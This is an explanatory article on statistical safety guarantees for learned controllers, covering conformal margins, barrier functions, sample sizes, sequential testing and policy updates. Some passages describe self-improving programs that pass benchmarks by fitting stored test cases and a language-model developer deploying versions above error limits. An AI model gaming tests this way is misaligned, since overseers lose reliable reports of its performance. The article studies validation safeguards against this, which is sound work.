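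Measuring each set's coverage also takes many runs. If a margin's true coverage is 91.5%, its measured coverage in 500 test runs will be below 90% about 10% of the time. If every margin were like this, about ten sets in 100 would look bad even though none were, and the tester would often reject a valid guarantee. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), test noise becomes negligible with a million or more test points.

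If the policy is fixed, testing many margins is practical in a fast simulator because one large pool of test errors can be used for all of them. But if the controller uses the margin to choose its actions, each margin produces a different policy and needs its own test runs. Testing 100 margins, with 1,000 calibration runs and 10,000 test runs for each, then takes 1.1 million runs.

### The finite-sample correction

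To turn an average guarantee into a nested one, the designer has to choose a larger margin. In their 2026 paper on robust controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this by replacing α with a smaller value:

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

They then use the calibration error at position (1−ᾱ)n, rounded up, as the margin.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof of the bound behind this formula. Let q be the margin that would cover exactly 90% of runs. The expected share of calibration errors below q is then 90%, but the chosen margin can be smaller than q only if that share is at least 1−ᾱ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share exceeds its expected value by at least α−ᾱ is at most exp(−2n(α−ᾱ)²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ᾱ gives the correction.

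For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With 200 calibration runs, the square root is 0.087, leaving ᾱ = 0.013. With 1,000 runs, it is 0.039, leaving ᾱ = 0.061. The table compares this formula with an exact rule, which uses the Beta distribution to find the smallest margin that satisfies the same guarantee. Binny and Dixit also work from the Beta distribution.

| Calibration runs | ᾱ | Margin by the formula | Average coverage | Margin by the exact rule | Average coverage |
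|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.013 | 198th smallest error | 98.5% | 188th | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 939th | 93.8% | 916th | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 9,123rd | 91.2% | 9,050th | 90.5% |

The formula is simple but requires more runs than necessary. With fewer than 150 calibration runs, ᾱ would be negative and the formula gives no margin. The exact rule needs only 29 runs and uses the largest error as the margin. The calculation is the same as for zero violations, since the largest of 29 errors is too small a margin only if all 29 runs fall within the safest 90%. Duchi also proves a sharper bound for small α. With 1,000 calibration runs and no correction, it limits the shortfall in coverage to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 from Hoeffding's inequality and 1.7 from the exact calculation.

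The correction affects how to read test results. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulate a robot in a maze with 200 calibration runs per round. In the last round, they measure 99.8% coverage against a target of 90%. The correction alone would give about 98.5% on average, and their method adds a further allowance for the change of policy. With this margin, an update could reduce coverage by eight points and the controller would still meet its target. A test with several thousand calibration runs would check much more strictly whether the allowance for updates is adequate.

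### Runs and seeds

To test a claim about a training method rather than about one policy, a researcher needs a sample of the policies the method produces. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, and different seeds give different policies. If a researcher trains ten policies and simulates each one 1,000 times, the 10,000 runs provide a lot of evidence about those ten policies but only ten samples of what the training method produces.

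Suppose nine of the ten policies never fail and the tenth fails in half its runs. The overall failure rate is 5%, and a calculation that treats all 10,000 runs as independent gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%. But if one training run in ten produces a policy like the tenth, training with ten new seeds has a 35% chance of producing no such policy, and the measured failure rate would then be zero. These 10,000 runs estimate the method's average failure rate only about as precisely as 21 independent runs would.

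It is safer to count policies than simulated runs. Suppose a researcher trains ten policies from different seeds, tests each thoroughly enough to be sure whether it meets its guarantee, and finds that all ten do. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the policies that the method produces could still be unsafe, because a method with that failure rate would produce ten safe policies in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Simulating the same ten policies for longer won't reduce the 26%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 10% are unsafe takes 29 seeds without an unsafe policy, and showing that fewer than 5% are takes 59.

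*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) studies robot policies trained in setups that a language model generates, and it counts trials this way. Each of its ten trials per task repeats both the generation and the training. When all ten succeed, it reports a two-sided Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate, close to the exact one-sided lower bound of 74%.

Readers can mistake the number of seeds for the number of training runs. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026), the seed changes how a simulated run starts, such as where an object lies, and each condition has 300 runs. Those runs give a good estimate of how a trained policy performs, but they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained it again.

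## How does testing change when the policy is updated again and again?

Most guarantees for updated policies cover one round at a time. In the maze simulation from the previous section, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set δ = 0.05 for each of 20 rounds. As the first section showed, 20 separate guarantees at this level do not ensure anything about all the rounds together. Even if the rounds failed independently, the guaranteed probability that all 20 margins are large enough would be only 0.95^20, or 36%.

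In the pedestrian paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a bound on how far the margin can be from its eventual value. The bound holds with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the δ values. Their simulation also used a δ of 0.05 in every round, so by round 20 the δ values add up to 1 and the guaranteed probability is zero.

Each round uses fresh calibration runs, so under such a guarantee the chance of a bad margin is at most 5%, whatever happened in earlier rounds. One bad margin in 20 rounds is therefore no evidence against the guarantee. Refuting it at 95% confidence would take four bad margins in those 20 rounds.

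Testing errors add up in the same way. If 20 successive policies all fail slightly too often, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Spending δ over the rounds

The usual remedy is to fix the total δ and divide it among the rounds. With 20 planned rounds and a total of 0.05, each round gets 0.0025. If the number of rounds is unknown, the shares can shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than the total:

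δ_j = 6δ / (π² j²)

Here j is the round number. The formula works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) uses it to decide which updates to a simulated robot policy to accept.

A smaller δ requires a larger correction to the safety margin. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.0025, the correction formula from the previous section subtracts 0.122 from α = 0.1, which leaves no usable margin. The table shows how many runs are needed to keep the correction at 0.087, its value in the maze simulation.

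| δ per round | Runs in round 1 | Runs in round 20 | Total for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 each time, with no joint guarantee | 200 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Equal shares of 0.05 | 400 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Shrinking shares of 0.05 | 234 | 634 | about 10,300 |

A single guarantee covering all 20 rounds requires twice as many runs as 20 separate guarantees, and somewhat more if the designer doesn't know when the updates will end. The number of runs per round then rises slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of δ, and reaches 1,156 in round 1,000.

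The tester can divide the allowed error in the same way. Confirming a 90% safety rate then takes 34 runs without a violation for the first policy, 91 for the twentieth and 165 for the thousandth.

### Scenarios that guided earlier updates

These calculations assume that the test runs did not influence the policy. Developers often break this assumption by testing every update on the same scenarios. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme case of a program that passes the benchmark by deciding every stored test case correctly, but has a 100% error rate on new data. A driving policy tuned for long enough on the same 500 simulated pedestrians could drift in this direction without anyone intending it.

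Choosing the best-looking checkpoint (a saved version of the policy from some point in training) biases the result even if nobody reuses a scenario. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each in 100 fresh runs. The best of them will show about five failures on average. Four or fewer would confirm a failure rate below 10%. A single checkpoint has a 2.4% chance of such a result, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets it is 38%. Testing the chosen checkpoint in 100 new runs brings the chance back to 2.4%.

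*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on a classification task. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest cover, and every round used the same 2,000 evaluation examples. When changes were selected by highest score alone, 75 of the about 390 changes accepted in 30 repetitions brought no improvement on separate data. Increasing the evaluation set to 10,000 examples reduced this number only to 71.

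Their own method, REUSE, made no false promotions. It reveals to the proposer only which change it accepted, if any, and divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred, so the share for each comparison becomes small very quickly. By round 50, after three accepted changes, each comparison gets less than a trillionth of the permitted error, compared with about one part in 33,000 if every round used fresh data and the shrinking shares described above.

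The final programs were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 percentage points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm in this task. This result is not very reassuring for a safety guarantee, because a single bad policy can break the guarantee while the policy is in use.

In a simulator, the simplest remedy is to freeze the new policy before drawing the random seeds for its test. Recorded traffic scenes and other scenarios that a simulator can't regenerate need a held-out set that developers never see. US Food and Drug Administration guidance on planned changes to medical software similarly calls for sequestered test data, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse, since developers learn something about it from each pass or fail.

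Testing on fresh scenarios doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. Ma and Wu searched for good actions in a simplified model whose predictions were wrong for large actions. After 256 adaptive queries, the model overstated the true success rate by 40.8 percentage points when the search reused its random draws and by 41.9 when every draw was new.

### Tests that allow constant monitoring

A tester who follows a policy through many updates will want to look at the results as they come in. The score from the previous section allows this. It doubles after each violation and shrinks to 8/9 of its value after each safe run. Statisticians call such a score an *e-process*. If the guarantee is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality.

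The tester can keep two scores for each policy, both starting at 1. The alarm score is the one just described. The confirmation score halves after a violation and grows by a factor of 19/18 after a safe run. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the confirmation score also stays the same on average.

Suppose the tester expects five updates and allows a 1% chance of each kind of error per update, 5% in total. The first score to reach 100 determines the outcome. If neither reaches 100 within 500 runs, the tester keeps the old policy. The results below are invented.

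| Update | Runs | Violations | Confirmation score | Alarm score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0 | 105 | below 0.001 | Accept |
| 2 | 127 | 3 | 102 | below 0.001 | Accept |
| 3 | 64 | 15 | below 0.001 | 102 | Reject |
| 4 | 500 | 45 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | Keep the old policy |
| 5 | 113 | 2 | 101 | below 0.001 | Accept |

The tester can check the results after every run without raising these error rates. But a test with a fixed number of runs at the same 1% level would have accepted update 1 after 44 safe runs instead of 86. A more aggressive confirmation score, which grows by a factor of 10/9 after each safe run and drops to zero after a violation, would also need only 44. But that score stays at zero after a violation, so it would have accepted updates 2 and 5 only if their first 44 runs had all been safe.

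Keeping a single alarm score across all updates would avoid dividing the error among them, so a threshold of 20 would be enough. However, a long safe period pushes the score so low that it reacts late. After 200 runs of a policy that fails 5% of the time, it would typically take about 150 runs to detect that the next policy fails 30% of the time. A new score started at the update takes about 37 runs, even with a threshold of 100.

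Computing such a score for every possible failure rate, not only 10%, produces a *confidence sequence*. At any moment, the failure rates whose scores haven't reached the threshold form a range. With a threshold of 20, the probability that this range contains the true rate at every moment is at least 95%.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences to test programs that rewrite themselves. In each round, the current program and all the candidates work through the same tasks in one random order, so each result for the current program can be used in every comparison. The method also uses results from earlier rounds to predict the new ones. It fixes these predictions before drawing the order, so poor predictions require extra runs but don't invalidate the test. In six recorded series of updates, it made no wrong decisions and needed on average 19.4%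 of the possible results to decide a round, compared with 39.9% for a method that assumed the worst possible value for every missing result. The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't protect against programs that overfit to them.

Researchers disagree about whether to control the error over the whole series. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, counts every change against a fixed error budget. *PACE* (2026) instead controls the error of each decision separately, because a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. When Sun and colleagues tried a fixed-size version of this approach on their forest task, four of about 190 promotions were false. That rate is low, but up to four of the 30 repetitions contained a false promotion. A claim that every deployed policy is safe depends on the error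 over the whole series.

### Testing old and new policies on the same scenarios

The previous section compared an old and a new policy on the same random scenarios. In the pedestrian simulation, both cars would meet a pedestrian with the same starting point and the same random wobble at each step. The pedestrian would still react differently to each car.

Testing both policies on the same scenarios saves runs when the same scenarios are difficult for both. Suppose the old policy fails in 10% of runs and the new one in 12%. In 2.5% of scenarios only the new policy fails, and in 0.5% only the old one does. Detecting the decline with 90% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 630 scenarios, or 1,260 runs. With separate scenarios for each policy, it takes about 4,200 runs of each, or 8,400 in total. If the two policies' failures were unrelated, sharing scenarios would save almost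 nothing.

The choice of statistical bound matters just as much. Ma and Wu calculate how many pairs are needed to show that a robot has not lost more than five percentage points on an old task, when both policies get the same result every time. For the first update and three required comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality requires 4,229 pairs per comparison because it allows for the largest possible differences, while exact binomial bounds on the number of disagreements require 117.

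One experiment compared the exact method with Hoeffding's inequality on a simple simulated pushing task, using 256 proposed updates across 32 seeds. With 2,000 runs for each update, the exact method accepted 81 updates and Hoeffding's inequality accepted none. With 20,000 runs for each update, the exact method accepted 229. Neither method accepted an update that violated the requirements.

This caution limited improvement. When the accepted policies became the starting points for later updates, the exact method with 2,000 runs missed 60% of the opportunities for an acceptable update and ended with a success rate of 60%. A learner that rehearsed old tasks and accepted every update reached 100% without forgetting any of them. Plain fine-tuning, also without a test, ended at 28%. The test was valuable only for the learner that tended to forget. The task, with one action per run, was also much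 simpler than most real robot tasks.

A paired test measures only the change between two policies. If the old policy already failed too often, a new one that is no worse may still fail too often.

### How small declines add up

Developers often accept an update if a test shows that it is not significantly worse than the current policy. Suppose each of five updates raises the failure rate by two percentage points, from 5% to 15% overall, and the developer compares each new policy with the one before it, using 200 separate runs of each. At the usual 5% significance level, all five updates would pass roughly 40% of the time. Comparing the final policy directly with the first, also with 200 runs of each, would detect the decline about 96% of the time.

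A stricter test requires evidence that the new policy is worse by no more than a fixed margin. But each update in a series can lose up to this margin, and the losses can add up, as the first section noted for safe policy improvement. Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*, which can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same problem for diagnostic software. It measures sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one measure and worsens the other by at most five points. In the simulation, each proposed update worsens one measure by 2.5 points and improves the other by 1.25 points,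 and the measure that worsens alternates from one update to the next.

When the test compared each update with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over 200 time steps, with only about nine updates approved. Feng and colleagues designed the proposed updates to cause a decline, so the result shows that bio-creep is possible but not how common it is. In another simulation, where the proposals alternately improved and got worse, comparing each one with the last approved version worked as well as any other rule.

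Comparing every update with the original version prevented most of the decline in the first simulation. In the second, the software lost much of what it had gained under this rule, because an update could be much worse than the version it replaced and still outperform the original. Sensitivity ended at 74.9%, versus 80.1% when each update was compared with the last approved version.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. One of their approval policies also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. In the first simulation, sensitivity ended at 77.8%. But the limit applies only within a window, and they conclude that controlling errors indefinitely would greatly reduce performance.

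To control the error, this kind of testing also needs data that are independent and come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Hospitals can't ensure that, but a tester with a simulator can draw every round's scenarios from the same distribution.

Sun and colleagues (2026) use this advantage to address bio-creep. They study software that decides from trial data whether two drug products are equivalent, and they want to limit false claims of equivalence. Before each update goes into use, their method freezes it, simulates new trials of products that are not equivalent, and computes an upper bound on the rate of false claims. This bound must stay below 4.52% in every simulated scenario, and the limit is the same for every update. Small declines can't add up beyond the limit, because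 each update is tested against it rather than against the previous version. The shrinking δ shares keep the chance of ever deploying a version above the limit to 0.5%, however many updates there are.

In 20 series of ten updates, a language model acted as the developer. With no test, it deployed a version with an error rate above 5% in every series, and the highest rate was 9.8%. It also deployed such a version in every series when an update only had to be significantly better at recognising equivalent products. Testing on a fixed set of simulated trials let such a version through in 20% of the series. The new method let none through. Its final versions had 82% of the power (the ability to recognise products that really are equivalent) that the developer reached when an oracle revealed each update's estimated error rate.

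The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the method simulates. In up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, the deployed versions falsely claimed equivalence more than 5% of the time, with a maximum of 5.8%. Sun and colleagues tested data analysis, not control, but a false claim of equivalence plays the same statistical role as an unsafe run. Like the 5% limit, a 90% safety rate is fixed, and a tester can apply it to every new policy in the same way.

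Some goals, such as keeping all the skills a robot has learned, have no natural fixed limit. Ma and Wu give the example of a success rate that rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. If each new policy were compared with the original and allowed a five-point margin, the last one would pass, because 26% is only four points below 30%. Ma and Wu therefore replace the reference policy whenever a test shows that the new one is at least as good. If all the tests are correct, the standard never falls, and the policy at 26% would fail as long as the earlier test had confirmed the rise to 90%.

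## How can a guarantee be carried from one policy to the next?

Every test in the previous section needs runs of the new policy. A car company without a trustworthy simulation of pedestrians can get such runs only by putting the new policy on the road, and the guarantee should hold before then. The company can instead record runs of the old policy and use them to calculate a safety margin large enough for the new one.

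### Conformal prediction

The margins in the earlier sections come from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. For the car and the pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy n times and compare the pedestrian's actual path with the predicted one.
2. Give each run a score, which is its largest prediction error at any time step.
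3. Sort the scores and pick a high one, q. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is the 901st smallest.
4. Use q as the safety margin.

The score has to be the largest error in a run because a single large error can cause a collision. Suppose the designer instead pooled the errors from all time steps and chose a margin that covers 90% of them. If the errors at different steps were independent, 99.5% of 50-step runs would contain at least one error above the margin.

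The proof takes two lines. A new run of the same policy is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking of all 1,001 scores. Its chance of landing among the lowest 901, and so at or below q, is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Nothing here depends on the shape of the error distribution or on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor simply gets a wide margin. (The nested guarantee needs a somewhat higher score, as the section on sample sizes explained.)

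The proof assumes that the policy stays the same, but using q as the margin changes it. The policy in turn affects the errors that determine the margin, and this circular dependence underlies the policy-induced shift described in the first section.

### Control barrier functions

In the first section's example where every run becomes unsafe, the controller is based on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a round obstacle, h can be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of the required distance.

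The controller may let h fall, but no faster than γh per unit of time, where γ is a constant. This limit shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge, so h never becomes negative. If h is 1 at the start and γ is 0.5, h is at least about 0.37 after two time units.

A controller can calculate only how fast h changes in its model. If the model's error is at most r, the real rate can be lower than the calculated one by at most r times the steepness of h (the length of its gradient). The controller therefore requires

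(rate of change of h in the model) + γh ≥ r × (steepness of h)

If the safe set is x ≥ 0, then h(x) = x, and this becomes the condition u + γx ≥ r from the second section. A controller that enforces it acts as a safety filter with a margin for model error.

### How a safety margin can cause the failure

In the wrong-sign example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, where x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0, the equations are

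model: dx/dt = u

real system: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

The size of the model error is the difference between the two, (2 + x)|u|.

The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, and each run lasts until T = 2. In the real system, this makes x rise. A run that starts at 0 ends at 0.82, and one that starts at 1 ends at 2.64, so every run is safe. The error is largest at the end of the run, where it lies between 0.85 and 1.39, with all values in that range equally likely. The margin that covers 90% of runs is

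r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 × e^0.6) ≈ 1.34

The designer builds the filter with this margin and γ = 0.5, so it requires u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The preferred input, −0.3, doesn't satisfy this for any x between 0 and 1, so the filter outputs the smallest input that does, 1.34 − 0.5x. In the real system, this input drives x toward the edge at a speed of at least 1.34. Even a run that starts at x = 1, as far from the edge as possible, leaves the safe set at about time 0.63.

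Because the model error grows with the input, every run now starts with an error of at least 2.5, nearly twice the margin.

The margin itself makes x fall. With a margin of zero, the filter would only require u ≥ −0.5x. It would choose an input between −0.3 and 0, and x would never fall. A margin larger than 1.34 makes things worse, because the filter then pushes harder in the wrong direction. Recalibrating doesn't help either, because the new controller's runs would give a margin of about 2.7, and the next round would give about 6.6. A run that starts at x = 0 begins with an error of exactly twice the margin, so no positive margin can cover it.

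The example is aimed at an earlier method by Hsu and Tsukamoto, which calculates the margin from one set of calibration runs and then uses that margin to build the controller.

### A margin that allows for its own effect

At least 90% of runs under the old policy have a largest error of at most q. If switching to the new policy, with the same starting point and random disturbances, raises a run's largest error by at most M, then at least 90% of runs under the new policy have a largest error of at most q + M. This makes q + M a valid margin for the new policy before anyone has run it.

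This argument comes from *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, a method for protecting predictions against tampered data. Here the policy update takes the place of the tampering.

The difficulty is that M depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin, which has to include M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get around this with a constant κ that limits how sensitive the errors are to the margin. If the margin changes by 0.1, no run's largest error may rise by more than 0.1κ. With r for the old margin and r′ for the new one, M is at most κ|r′ − r|, and the new margin has to satisfy

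r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If the margin shrinks, |r′ − r| equals r − r′, and if it grows, |r′ − r| equals r′ − r. Collecting the terms with r′ gives the smallest solution in each case:

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r

If the old margin is 2, the calibrated value q is 1 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is (1 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3 ≈ 1.23. Reducing the margin by 0.77 can raise the errors by at most 0.3 × 0.77 ≈ 0.23, so the new margin equals q plus the largest possible increase. Plain recalibration would have set the margin to 1, with no allowance for the pedestrians' reaction to the bolder plan.

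When q is above the old margin, the rule has to set the new margin above q, because raising the margin may increase the errors. The table shows how the new margin depends on κ.

| κ | New margin if r = 2 and q = 1 | New margin if r = 1 and q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain recalibration) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.38 | 3.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | no solution |

If κ is 1 or more, each increase in the margin may raise the errors by at least as much, so a margin that is too small may never become large enough to cover them. In the wrong-sign example, κ is at least 2 for margins above 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

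Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues introduced the rule in the pedestrian paper, along with a more exact version. This version computes the new plan for each candidate margin and measures how much it differs from the old one, instead of bounding the difference in advance. It needs fewer assumptions, but the planner has to solve a complete planning problem for every candidate.

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend the idea to teams of robots, with a separate margin for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Changing the drones' margin can change the ground vehicles' errors, so the allowance for each class must also cover changes in the other classes' margins.

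The robots in a team also influence one another, so their errors are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore compute one score per mission for each class. If at least four of five robots must keep their errors within the margin, the score is the second-largest of the five errors. Two hundred missions with five robots each then count as 200 data points, not 1,000.

### What the guarantee needs

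For the new policy and its new margin, the theorem gives the nested guarantee described in the first section. It rests on several conditions.

The pedestrian paper suggests choosing a very large first margin to make the first plan safe. This matters only for the first round, because the guarantee for each later round depends on the calibration runs from the round before, and those runs are equally informative if some of them end in a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) therefore don't require the first policy to be safe, although every run must start inside the safe set. An unsafe first round does no harm in a simulator, but on a road the designer needs the very large margin, and there may be no plan that satisfies it.

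**The planning problem must stay feasible.** A large margin can leave the planner without a solution, as the second section explained, and the growing branch of the rule can produce very large margins. In the table, κ = 0.9 leads to a margin of 11. The pedestrian paper lets the designer restrict the margin to a fixed range, which caps it at a maximum. With a maximum of 8, the errors could reach 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, which exceeds the margin, so the inequality fails. Capping the margin is safe only if the maximum is known to be large enough for every policy the planner might produce.

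The most demanding condition is that κ is a true bound, because it then has to hold for practically every run and not only on average. This rules out sudden changes of behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian waits for any car faster than 20 km/h and steps out in front of slower ones. Slowing the car from 20.1 to 19.9 km/h then moves the pedestrian by several metres, which no useful κ can cover.

A planner's output can also change abruptly. The pedestrian paper proves that the plan changes smoothly with the margin if the planning problem is convex and has a single best solution. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Avoiding a pedestrian is not convex, because the car can pass in front or behind, but the average of those two paths may go through the pedestrian. A slightly larger margin can make the planner switch sides, so smoothness is an additional assumption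 for the car.

A simulator is well suited to checking κ because it can replay the same pedestrian under both plans. The bound is false if the largest error rises by more than κ|r′ − r| in even one pair of runs, but rare failures weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the bound fails in 1% of runs, the share of runs guaranteed to stay within the margin falls from at least 90% to at least 89%.

Only the policy can change between rounds; starting points and random disturbances must come from the same distribution every time. For example, if pedestrians remember last month's car and approach the new one differently, the old and new versions of the same run no longer match.

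The formula with κ also covers only updates that change the margin. Many learned policies change in other ways, such as when engineers retrain a neural network. The general theorem covers these updates, but M must then be based on the largest change in the control input that the update causes at any state. Retraining can greatly change a network's output in situations that were rare in training, which makes the allowance very large.

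### Why the calculated bound can be useless

The constant κ is the product of two sensitivities. One is how much a plan can change when the margin changes, and the other, β, is how much the errors can change when the plan changes. Both papers give a formula for β that follows the worst case step by step. If two versions of a pedestrian are slightly apart, the car affects them slightly differently, so the gap may widen by a fixed percentage at each step and grow exponentially with the length of the run.

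In the pedestrian simulation, the bound can be much larger than the greatest possible difference between two runs. As long as the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart, a gap between two versions of a run can widen by up to 7.6% per step. Over 50 steps, the formula gives a β of about 190. This means that if two plans never differ by more than 1 in velocity, the bound on the difference in the pedestrian's final position is about 190 distance units. But the car changes the pedestrian's speed by at most 1 in either version, and a run lasts five time units, so the two positions can never be more than ten units apart. For a run twice as long, the formula gives about 15,000, while the actual limit is 20.

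A κ based on this β is far too large to be useful. When the margin keeps the car away from the pedestrian, raising it by 1 forces the car to be one unit farther away. Within five time units, that requires a velocity change of at least 0.2, so κ is at least 0.2 × 190 = 38. With κ = 38, the margin shrinks by only 1/39 of its distance to q each round. If q is ever above the current margin, the rule has no solution.

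Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the sensitivities from data. The designer picks a grid of margins, computes the plan for each, simulates runs with each plan, and takes the steepest change between any two grid points as the estimate. The true maximum may be steeper than any change in the sample, so the estimate is a valid bound only with some probability 1−δ_β, and only if the data cover the range densely enough. This lowers the confidence in the guarantee from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β, or from 95% to 90% if δ and δ_β are both 5%.

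Estimating κ has another drawback, which is harder to quantify. The designer has to run the policies for a range of margins, including small ones that may be unsafe, but the rule was meant to extend the guarantee to new policies without running them. A designer who can run all these policies in a realistic simulator could calibrate each one on its own runs and would not need κ.

The rule is more useful when the simulator is only partly realistic. The designer could estimate κ in simulation and measure q in real traffic. This requires simulated pedestrians to react to a change of plan at least as strongly as real ones do, which is a weaker requirement than predicting their paths correctly. It is still an assumption about people, and the calibration runs can't confirm it in advance for plans that nobody has driven.

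### Does the margin settle?

A margin has reached a fixed point, r*, when it equals the 90% quantile of the errors that it produces. Recalibrating then changes nothing, apart from sampling error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each round changes the distance to this point as follows:

new distance ≤ (2κ × old distance + sampling error) / (1 − κ)

Ignoring sampling error, the distance is certain to shrink only if 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1, that is, if κ is below 1/3. When κ = 0.3, the distance falls by at least a seventh per round. If the sampling error in q never exceeds C, the margin eventually stays within C/(1 − 3κ) of the fixed point, or 10C when κ = 0.3.

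If κ is above 1/3, the safety guarantee for each round still holds, but the proof that the margin settles no longer applies. That proof restricts κ more than necessary because it applies the worst case of the growing branch to every round. Without sampling error, that case can occur only once. If the margin starts below r*, the rule raises it to r* or higher in one step. If it starts above r*, it moves down toward r* without crossing it, and each round leaves at most 2κ/(1 + κ) of the distance. This fraction is below 1 for every κ below 1, and is 0.75 for κ = 0.6.

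Sampling error can push the margin below r* again, but if the errors are bounded, the margin's distance from r* is also bounded. This matters for interpreting the simulations because some use values of κ well above 1/3.

Approaching from above also keeps the intermediate policies safe, because the margin at every stage is at least as large as the errors require, again apart from sampling error.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

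Binny and Dixit also look for a fixed point, but they don't use a bound like κ to protect the rounds on the way there. Their algorithm begins with a margin of zero, runs the controller, calculates q from the runs, and moves the margin most of the way toward q:

r′ = (1 − s)r + sq

The smoothing weight s is 0.8 or 0.9 in the simulations. The loop ends when the margin barely changes from one round to the next.

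When the margin is shrinking, smoothing uses the same formula as the rule above, with a weight of 0.8 corresponding to κ = 0.25. For example, with an old margin of 2 and q = 1, both give 1.20. The two methods differ when the old margin is too small. With an old margin of 1 and q = 2, smoothing gives 1.80, which is less than the 2 that the old policy's errors required, while the rule gives 2.33.

The algorithm's first margins are too small because it starts from zero, so Binny and Dixit guarantee safety only for the policy at the fixed point. They prove that the process converges if the controller and the calibration together are insensitive enough that each round brings any two distributions of runs closer together.

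Binny and Dixit measure the distance between distributions as an average over runs, and argue that under mild assumptions the margin moves no more than this average does. This is a weak point in their argument, because the margin is a quantile, and a quantile can move much further than the average. Suppose the error is 0.2 in 90.5% of runs and 1.2 in the rest. If a new policy raises the error from 0.2 to 1.2 in just 1% of all runs, the average change is 0.01, but the margin that covers 90% of runs jumps from 0.2 to 1.2. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a bound on the change in every run, which is a much stronger assumption.

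The theorem also describes what happens after infinitely many rounds when each distribution is known exactly. A real loop stops after a few rounds, when the margin changes by less than a tolerance such as 0.1, but a small change doesn't prove that the margin has reached a fixed point. When Binny and Dixit let their loop run longer with three vehicles, the margins started to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable.

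Cherenson and Panagou draw the same distinction between coverage after every update and convergence to a fixed point. They also point to methods that continually adjust the margin while the system operates, some of which control only the long-run average failure rate. Under such a guarantee, several weeks with few failures can offset a week with many, as with weak violation.

| | Rule with κ | Recalibrating until the margin settles |
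|---|---|---|
| Which policies the guarantee covers | Each new policy, one round at a time | The policy at the fixed point |
| First margin | Large, if the first round must be safe | Zero |
| When q is above the old margin | Goes beyond q | Stops short of q |
| Main assumption | A known limit on the change in every run | Low enough sensitivity for convergence |
| Main risk | κ is wrong, or so large that the margin hardly moves | Unsafe early rounds, or a margin that doesn't settle |

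If a robot learns among people, only the rule with κ offers protection during learning. If all the learning takes place in a simulator, unsafe early rounds do no harm, and the designer can obtain a guarantee for the final policy more simply than by proving convergence. The designer freezes the policy, collects fresh calibration runs and recalculates q. If q is no larger than the margin the policy already uses, the ordinary conformal guarantee applies to that policy in that simulator, however the designer arrived at it. If q is larger, the designer must change the policy and check again, dividing the permitted error among all the attempts.

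## What have simulations of carried-over guarantees found?

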